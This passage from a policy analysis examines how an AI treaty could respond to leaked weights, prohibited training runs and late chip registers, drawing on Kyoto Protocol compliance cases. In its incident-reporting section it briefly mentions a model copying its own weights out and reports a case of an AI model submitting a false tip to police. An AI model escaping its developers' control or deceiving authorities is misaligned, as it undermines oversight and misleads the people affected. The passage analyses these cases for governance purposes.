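Even if a model is completely deleted, its owner still has the training code, the data and a list of mistakes to avoid. Training a replacement would also be cheap. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the computing for a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $1.8 million on the slower assumptions, and a run the size of Kimi K2.5 costs about $10 million. An owner who kept 1,000 chips could replace the 10^24 FLOP model in about a month.

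Deletion therefore gains little time unless the violator also gives up chips. The violator need not destroy them, because the agency could move them to a monitored site. The book's draft normally requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so that inspectors can watch, but it allows faster transfers for safety or security reasons.

Restoring the balance between rivals would require a state to give up a very large share of its chips. On Gan's assumptions, it would have to give up three-quarters of them to halve the speed of its research. A small state might agree to this under heavy pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so.

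Knowledge is harder to confiscate than chips, but few people may have the most important knowledge. The book's draft cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of computing power to build a frontier model. Inspectors could realistically interview a group of that size. The draft also allows auditors inside high-risk organisations and has each government set up a secure system for reporting and containing forbidden discoveries that researchers make by accident.

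One of the draft's precedents is the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The centre paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. This gave them a reason not to sell what they knew, which is probably the best an AI treaty could achieve as well.

### Containing leaked weights

Nobody can recall weights once strangers have downloaded them, but a quick response can limit how many people get them and what those people can do with them.

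Takedowns work best in the first hours, when a few hosts may hold most of the copies. Since 2022, European law has given hosting services one hour to remove terrorist content after receiving an order from a national authority. An AI treaty could require its parties to impose the same duty for leaked weights, and the developer could supply a digital fingerprint of the files so that hosts could find exact copies automatically. This would mostly stop casual users, because a spy agency or a determined criminal group would get the files elsewhere.

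Computing power limits how widely someone can use a leaked model. One copy of a large model may need only a server or two, but running thousands of copies at once would require tens of thousands of chips. Few groups own that many, so most would have to rent them from cloud companies, which could refuse to run the model if they recognised it.

Recognising a leaked model is the difficult part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and checks them against the job the operator declared. Inspectors could perhaps search the same snapshots for leaked weights, although retraining would change the weights. One version of the processor might take less than two years to design and test, according to the paper, so it would not help with a leak today.

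The book's draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain an existing model. On the slower assumptions, sixteen H100s, about the most that may go unmonitored, would need half a year to reach that limit. The limit would prevent large improvements to a leaked model but not its misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing.

### How defenders used a head start

The remaining option is to repair whatever the model could attack. The best evidence on how this works comes from Project Glasswing, which involved a model that did not leak. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before similar models became common.

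Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of which were still unrepaired. Some organisations then moved quickly. Later that month Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that a single release fixed 271 flaws the model had identified. But Mozilla has a professional security team and updates most users' browsers automatically, advantages that a hospital with old equipment lacks.

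The value of the head start is also uncertain. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The head start was partly over by then, because on 9 June, about two months after the programme began, Anthropic had released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

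After a leak, defenders would get no head start unless they already had the model. If the thieves published the weights, attackers and defenders would begin on the same day, and the attackers could also learn from each published repair, as Epoch AI did with Firefox. If the thieves kept the weights private, defenders might have weeks before the thieves used them widely, provided the developer admitted the theft at once. Staged access is therefore a useful precaution even when a developer has no plan to release a model. A treaty body could keep a list of software makers, hospitals and power companies to alert and, without giving them the weights, tell them what the stolen model can do.

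### How soon companies must report

Three sets of rules give AI companies deadlines for reporting incidents, although none is part of an international agreement on AI development. The EU's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

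| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
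| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines suit investigations better than containment. A one-gigabit connection could transfer Kimi K3's weights 36 times in five days. California's law has a larger gap. It counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign government and not have to report it to the state until someone was hurt. The EU code avoids this gap by covering the theft itself, and it also covers cases where a model copies its own weights out.

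The reports also go to regulators, not to other countries or to the organisations that would have to defend themselves. An AI treaty would need a second step, with its own deadline, in which the regulator's government tells the other parties.

All the deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The tip was marked as spam, and none of the rules in the table clearly covers an incident that hurt nobody. But the delay was about four times as long as the longest deadline, and a company could take that long to detect a serious incident and still report it on time. A treaty that sets a notification deadline should therefore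 also require companies to keep and check the logs that would reveal an incident.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have published very little about how they will do it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed the idea to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026.

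Both governments confirmed the agreement after the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave equally little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry's statement also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

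In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel through which the US and China could alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

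Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

The channel seems mainly meant to prevent an accidental war. American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the other government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A warning within minutes would be much faster than any deadline in the table. But nothing public suggests that either side must report stolen weights or a forbidden training run. Lonergan stresses that the arrangement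 has no enforcement or verification and treats it as a voluntary way to build confidence.

An obvious model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which are open around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in copying them but notes that the two governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. Washington would need such reports before it could warn Beijing.

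People who receive a warning also need to understand it and be able to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither government has a single institution with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, for example, CAISI can evaluate a model but cannot block its release. An earlier dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing the dialogue with general diplomats and security officials and leaving out the institutions that had technical capacity or authority over the models. A treaty could reduce that risk by naming the responsible office in each country and requiring regular test calls.

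### Early notice and the fear of penalties

A government can report an incident without admitting a breach. It might report only that weights are missing. Whether it broke the treaty depends on who took them and whether the site had the required security. Investigators may need months to establish that, and a notice has to go out sooner to be useful. The EU code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

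Such a clause helps only if silence isn't the better bet. Let P be the penalty if others discover the breach, q the chance that they do, and R the penalty after a prompt report. A government that cares only about penalties will report if

R < qP

With q at 32 per cent, the level of monitoring that just deters cheating in Gan's model, R has to be less than about a third of P, so halving the penalty for those who report would not be enough. Discovery is likely when thieves publish the weights and unlikely when a spy quietly copies them, so the incentive to report is weakest when an early warning would help defenders most.

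Companies have acted on the incentive to hide a breach in the past. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and stayed silent for a year. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing the investigation.

American aviation handles the problem better. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations.

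An AI treaty could offer something similar for accidents and thefts. But if a prompt report earned full forgiveness, a government could complete a forbidden run, report it the same day and keep the model. The leniency should therefore apply only to punishment. The violator would still have to let inspectors seal the model and, if necessary, take its chips.

The book's draft requires a government to report any illegal run it discovers on its territory, but discourages it from doing so. The provision promises no leniency, and the report could even supply the "credible evidence" that allows another party to attack the site. Exempting a site from Protective Actions once its government has reported it and admitted inspectors would remove the strongest reason to stay silent. The exemption could lapse as soon as the government stopped cooperating.

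## Deciding which cases need the fast track

Thefts of weights and secret training runs will make up only a small part of a treaty body's work. The draft by Scher and colleagues has each state update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days, so with 100 parties the body would receive more than 400 updates a year, and some would be late or wrong. Sending inspectors within 24 hours over every mistake would waste their time and annoy the parties, but a letter would be too slow to stop a training run that lasts three days.

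### Three possible designs

A treaty could keep a single facilitative procedure, like the ozone treaty's, and shorten it. Continuous monitoring of chips would remove most of the delay, and a standing committee that met online every week could remove much of the rest. The ozone treaty's 198 parties are already subject to a procedure of this kind, so governments know what they would be accepting. With only one procedure, no state could delay a case by arguing about which one applies. But the committee would still act by writing letters, and could not enter a building or stop a computer.

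An agreement could instead treat every suspected breach as an arms control matter, with inspections, deadlines in hours and a formal finding. This suits an agreement that covers few important sites and whose parties expect each other to cheat. Staff would stay in practice by using the procedure constantly, and a state could not gain time by calling its breach minor. But even a case about a register filed late would begin with an accusation, and states might be as reluctant to raise small problems as they have been to request challenge inspections of chemical sites.

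Two tracks make sense if the cases really are different. A ministry that can't fill in its register needs software and training, while a site running a prohibited job on its chips needs to stop the job. Governments may also accept strong powers more readily if they know the powers apply to few cases. The drawback is that someone has to sort the cases quickly, often with poor information, and putting a dangerous case on the slow track may do more harm than using one mediocre procedure for every case.

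### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol has tested the two-track design the longest. Ten of its Compliance Committee's 20 members sit in a facilitative branch, which gives advice and arranges help. The other ten sit in an enforcement branch, which decides whether a developed country has broken the rules on emissions, accounting or trading. Under the committee's rules, reprinted in UNEP's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, members serve as individuals rather than as delegates. The country concerned can argue its case but must leave the room before the members decide. If they can't agree, three-quarters of those voting can adopt a decision. In the enforcement branch, a decision also needs a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the rest. No single country has a veto, whereas the paper's draft AI treaty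 gives the United States and China one each.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches assign each case within seven days, mostly according to which obligation it concerns. The enforcement branch then checks that the case has enough evidence and is not trivial. Cases about a country's right to trade emission units follow an expedited procedure, probably because a country with unreliable accounts could sell units it doesn't have.

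| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a branch | 1 week | 1 week |
| Preliminary check | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| The country's written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if the country asks for one | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks | No extra time |
| Second written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
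| Total | 36 weeks | 15 weeks |

The branch can extend the ordinary deadlines. In the expedited procedure, the deadlines for the two findings take priority over the other time limits, so a country can't postpone the decision by using all the time those limits allow. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but it would need shorter deadlines. Under the faster training assumptions, about 110 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 15 weeks, so the expedited procedure would be too slow for any larger cluster even if the case began on the first day of the run.

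#### Greece, from question to decision

On 28 December 2007 the treaty's secretariat received a report in which an expert review team doubted that Greece could keep running its system for counting emissions. Technical responsibility for the system had moved from a contractor to the environment ministry earlier that year. The reviewers could not establish who was now responsible for what, and they could not meet the new staff. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) gives most of the later dates.

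The Committee treated the case as received on 31 December, and the enforcement branch decided on 22 January to proceed. It held a hearing on 4 and 5 March and adopted a preliminary finding against Greece on 6 March. Greece sent further arguments on 8 April. The branch confirmed its finding by eight votes to one on 17 April. The case had taken 108 days, three more than the 15 weeks in the table.

Greece lost the right to trade emission units and had three months to write a plan for repairing its system. It sent one in July, and the enforcement branch asked for a better one in October. On 13 November 2008 the branch restored Greece's rights, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. The whole case took less than eleven months. The enforcement branch achieved this good result even though the underlying problem was the kind of administrative weakness that facilitation is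 supposed to fix.

Most of the enforcement branch's early cases were similar. The legal scholar Alexander Zahar lists faults in the national systems of Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, and one in Canada's registry of emission units. He finds that countries soon repaired most of them. The prospect of losing access to the carbon market probably helped.

Most of the delay in Canada's registry case came before the case reached the branch. Canada submitted the report that led to the case on 15 March 2007, and the expert review came out almost thirteen months later, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008). The branch then took 62 days to hear Canada and drop the case. The Committee worried that a shortage of qualified reviewers could undermine its work. An AI treaty with a fast decision-making body and too few inspectors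 would have the same problem.

Kyoto also had no interim measures for these cases. The preliminary finding against Greece took effect only when the final decision confirmed it six weeks later. That delay was tolerable because the case concerned the reliability of a set of accounts.

#### Canada leaves before anyone can judge it

The facilitative branch did much less. UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017) recounts that in 2007 and 2009 the Committee asked the treaty's parties what it could do about countries that were very late with their national reports. The parties urged those countries to report but never answered the question. The branch also had a mandate to warn countries that seemed likely to miss their emission targets, but it agreed on how to do so only in February 2012, less than eleven months before the first target period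 ended. It then looked at Italy, Austria and Croatia, and concluded each time that it had too little information to act.

By then Canada was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011 and said it formalised "what we have said since 2006", according to the research institute IISD (2011). He said staying would cost about $14 billion in foreign carbon credits, according to a Globe and Mail report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011). The withdrawal would take effect on 15 December 2012, according to the notice in United Nations' *Canada* (2011). The target period ended 16 days after that date, and the enforcement branch could not judge a country's emissions until the period was over.

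The facilitative branch wrote to Canada in February 2012. According to UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), Canada replied that it would no longer be a party by the time its compliance was assessed, and that it saw "little value in further engagement". The facilitative branch closed the matter. In July 2013 the enforcement branch discussed whether to take it up, but several members thought the branch had no power to do so, and it took no action.

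A tougher procedure might have made Canada leave sooner. But the government had openly refused to carry out the treaty for more than five years before the branch sent its first warning, and help or pressure in 2007 would at least have had time to work. Sebastian Oberthür and René Lefeber similarly called the little-used facilitative branch the system's main weakness in *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls* (2012), though they thought the overall design set a benchmark for later treaties. They were partly judging their own work, since both had sat in the enforcement branch for the Greek case.

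Withdrawal could defeat an AI procedure in the same way. Under the four months' notice that Finke recommends, a state that gave notice on the day its case began would have left before Kyoto's ordinary procedure was half finished. The secretariat's note on Canada mentions a possible remedy from the Espoo Convention, which covers environmental assessments of projects that affect neighbouring countries. A state that withdraws from that convention must still complete the procedure for any project it has already notified. An AI treaty could likewise keep inspections, halts and seals in force until the case ends, although a government determined to leave might ignore them.

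### The argument for facilitation

Lawyers were already debating whether to help or punish countries that breach treaties when the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee first met. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes one school that favours assistance, often citing the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure, and another that favours strict enforcement. The case for assistance applies to AI in several ways.

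The treaty body depends on what states report about themselves, as the ozone Committee does in nearly all its cases. A government that expects help will admit that its records are a mess or that it has lost track of some chips while the problem is still small, but one that expects an accusation will wait and may hope that nobody notices.

Many lapses would also come from weak capacity. If Greece, a member of the European Union, could lose control of its emission accounts when a contract changed hands, a government with a new three-person AI office could easily miscount its chips. Penalties would not give that office the skills to count them correctly. Few people could teach those skills, and they would be unavailable to help if the treaty made them all investigators.

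Finally, harsh procedures may keep states out. The IPCC cites the lawyer Shinya Murase's warning that sanctions were highly undesirable in a treaty that covered only a third of the world's emissions. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when compliance became expensive, and Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) noted that Canada, Japan and Russia had already refused new targets. A state outside an AI treaty would have no register, no resident inspectors and no duty to report a theft, so a mild treaty may protect everyone better than a strict one if it gets that state to join.

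These are good reasons to be lenient about blame and punishment, but much weaker reasons to respond slowly. Forgiving a penalty does the other parties little harm, whereas a grace period can use up all the time they have to respond. One exchange of letters with a five-day deadline takes more than 40 per cent of the 12 days in which 1,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run, and a second leaves two days for everything else. If the committee then gives the state another chance to explain, it is in effect allowing the run to finish.

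The treaty can avoid this by separating two decisions that Kyoto combined. Kyoto's enforcement branch declares a breach and suspends trading in the same document, so a country faces no restrictions until the branch has ruled against it. A fast track for AI should decide only what to stop, seal or inspect now. The slow track can decide later whether the state is at fault and whether it needs money or a penalty.

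Even then, states may be reluctant to speak frankly. Kyoto's rules let the advisory and enforcement branches use each other's information, so what a country told the advisory branch in confidence might have been used as evidence against it. An AI treaty couldn't prevent this sharing, because reports of missing model weights have to reach the fast track within minutes. But it could forbid using a voluntary report to increase a penalty.

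### Four routing questions

The staff who receive a case could sort it by asking four questions:

1. Could the breach finish before the next regular meeting?
2. Can anyone undo its effect?
3. Is the evidence specific?
4. Is the state cooperating?

A case belongs on the fast track if the breach could finish soon and nobody could then undo it, whatever the answers to the other questions. The quality of the evidence should determine how intrusive the first step is. A vague tip might justify a request for records, while measurements from one building on one night could justify a visit or a brief halt. The state's cooperation should determine whether the treaty's staff offer help or give orders, but it should not slow the case down, because a state that is trying to delay will probably look very cooperative.

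The Kyoto Protocol allows seven days to assign a case, more than twice the time a prohibited run takes on 10,000 H100s. An AI treaty would need a duty officer on call at all hours who can answer the questions within an hour or two and who treats an unanswered question as a reason to act quickly. A vote would be a mistake because it would take longer and might let the suspect keep its own case off the fast track.

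A simple formula can replace some of the judgement. On the faster assumptions, the number of days needed for 10^24 FLOP is roughly 11,700 divided by the number of H100s. If the slow track usually takes 90 days, any case involving more than 130 unexplained chips would go to the fast track automatically. The treaty's staff would have to update the formula as chips improve.

The table applies the questions to four invented cases.

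| Case | Could it finish before the next meeting? | Can anyone undo it? | Specific evidence? | Cooperating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register ten days late | No sign of a serious breach | Yes | Yes, a missed date | Yes |
| 1,000 chips missing | Yes, in 12 to 29 days | Not a finished run | The number, but not the place | Unclear |
| Suspected run on 10,000 chips | Yes, in about one to three days | Only before a usable copy exists | Measurements from one site | Unclear |
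| Reported theft of weights | Yes, within hours | Only while every copy is traceable | Yes | Yes |

#### A late register

The state asks for two more weeks because the official who kept the register has resigned. Greece had the same kind of problem, and this case belongs on the slow track. The secretariat can send someone to help rebuild the records.

Inspectors should not wait indefinitely for the register, though, because they need it to know where the chips are. If it is still missing after 30 days, they should visit the sites and count the chips themselves. The visit would help an overworked ministry and expose a state that had let its paperwork lapse on purpose.

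#### A thousand missing chips

If a register lists 10,000 H100s at a site and inspectors count 9,000, the 1,000 missing chips would cost about $31 million at the price in the draft agreement. They may have failed and gone back to the manufacturer, or a clerk may have entered one shipment twice, much as Zambia double-counted its refrigerants. A shortfall this large still puts the case on the fast track, but the first step can be as mild as requesting the records for each missing serial number within 24 hours.

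The time available for a prohibited run begins when someone last saw the chips, which may be long before the count. If the previous inspection was 90 days earlier, 1,000 chips could have finished three runs even under the slower assumptions. Inspectors therefore have to look for a finished model as well as the chips.

Suppose the state then accounts for 900 of them. A prohibited run with the other 100 would take at least 117 days, but 90 of those days may already have passed, so the case should stay on the fast track. If only 20 were missing, a run would take about 19 months, and the case could move to the slow track.

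#### A suspected run in progress

An operator says it is using its 10,000 chips to answer users' questions, but the site's power use and network traffic look more like training. The duty officer tells the resident inspectors to halt the suspicious job for up to 48 hours while they rerun part of the declared work on other chips. Because most first alarms are likely to be false, the officer halts only that job and accuses nobody. If the rerun supports the operator's account, the job resumes and the case ends. If it suggests training, a panel can extend the halt.

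An operator who stops the job voluntarily deserves credit, but inspectors should still secure the saved copies. If the suspected site is hidden, the same answers lead to a challenge inspection without a request for an explanation first.

#### A reported theft

A case can need the fast track even when the government involved is cooperating. If a government reports, as the treaty requires, that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model, the thief could still publish them at any moment. The treaty's staff should warn the other parties the same day, give hosting companies the digital fingerprint of the files and help the developer find out where the copies went.

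Meanwhile, the slow track can examine whether the site had the required security, and the case may end in an offer of better equipment. Kyoto's rules contain a small precedent for trusting a state that reports itself, because a case a country brings against itself skips the check for sufficient evidence.

### How the two tracks can interfere

#### States may reclassify their cases

A state that needs another week can ask for the slow track by claiming that a training run is routine testing or that missing chips are a clerical error. Kyoto's rules would make this fairly easy, because they let the enforcement branch refer a case to the facilitative branch at any time but contain no matching rule for sending it back. An AI treaty has more need of a rule for returning cases to the fast track, since a case that seems harmless can become dangerous overnight.

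It would be a warning sign if a country's cases kept moving to the slow track shortly before inspections, or if slow-track cases later turned out to involve a finished model. Moving a case to the slow track should not lift a seal, cancel a visit or restart a deadline. Staff should move a case only after inspectors have seen the chips or weights in question, and it should return to the fast track automatically if the state misses a deadline.

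#### Emergency powers may become routine

Officials who can halt a job on thin evidence will be tempted to do it often, because they are blamed for missed breaches while the operator pays for needless halts. Accusers may also have their own reasons to exaggerate. If doubtful cases fill the fast track, its staff will have less time for the real ones, and governments will begin to resist every order.

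The number of halts is a weak sign of harassment by itself, because it depends on the number of sites and tests. A better sign is the share of halts that officials extend beyond the first deadline, especially without new evidence. Each order should therefore expire after a set time, perhaps 48 hours if a duty officer issued it and 14 days if a panel did, and only people who did not issue the order should be able to extend it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts set no such limit for pauses in declared runs. Publishing the figures for each country would make a pattern of harassment easier to see.

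Expiry dates also carry a risk, because a job that really is prohibited restarts by default if the panel can't meet in time.

#### An unused track may decay

If the treaty succeeded, the fast track would have little to do. After a few quiet years, governments might leave posts empty, send junior officials to the panel and question the budget. States would then have less reason to fear the fast track. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it was the gentle track, the facilitative branch, that fell into disuse. By mid-2017 it had never acted under two of its specific functions.

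An emergency body should not depend on donations, as the Kyoto committee partly did. For 2008 and 2009, the committee had about $1 million from the regular climate budget and planned to use another $1 million from voluntary contributions. By October 2008, it had only about $554,000 of the voluntary money, including what was left from the year before.

Standing membership matters as much. Every member of Kyoto's committee has an alternate, who votes when the member is absent and takes over if the member resigns. Two of the nine people who voted on Greece's final decision were alternates, and without them the branch would apparently have lacked its quorum of three-quarters. The ozone committee had no alternates to fill its vacancy in 2026. Kyoto's committee can also make decisions electronically, and in 2008 it assigned cases, carried out preliminary checks and elected its officers this way,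 without a meeting.

Drills would show whether all this still works. The staff could raise a mock alarm twice a year, without warning, at a site that has agreed in advance to take part, and time how long it takes to reach the duty officer, assemble the panel and stop a harmless job. Rising times, expired visas and unanswered calls would show the parties what to fix before a real case. Between drills and real cases, the inspectors should make routine visits, which keep their skills current and help them get to know the sites.
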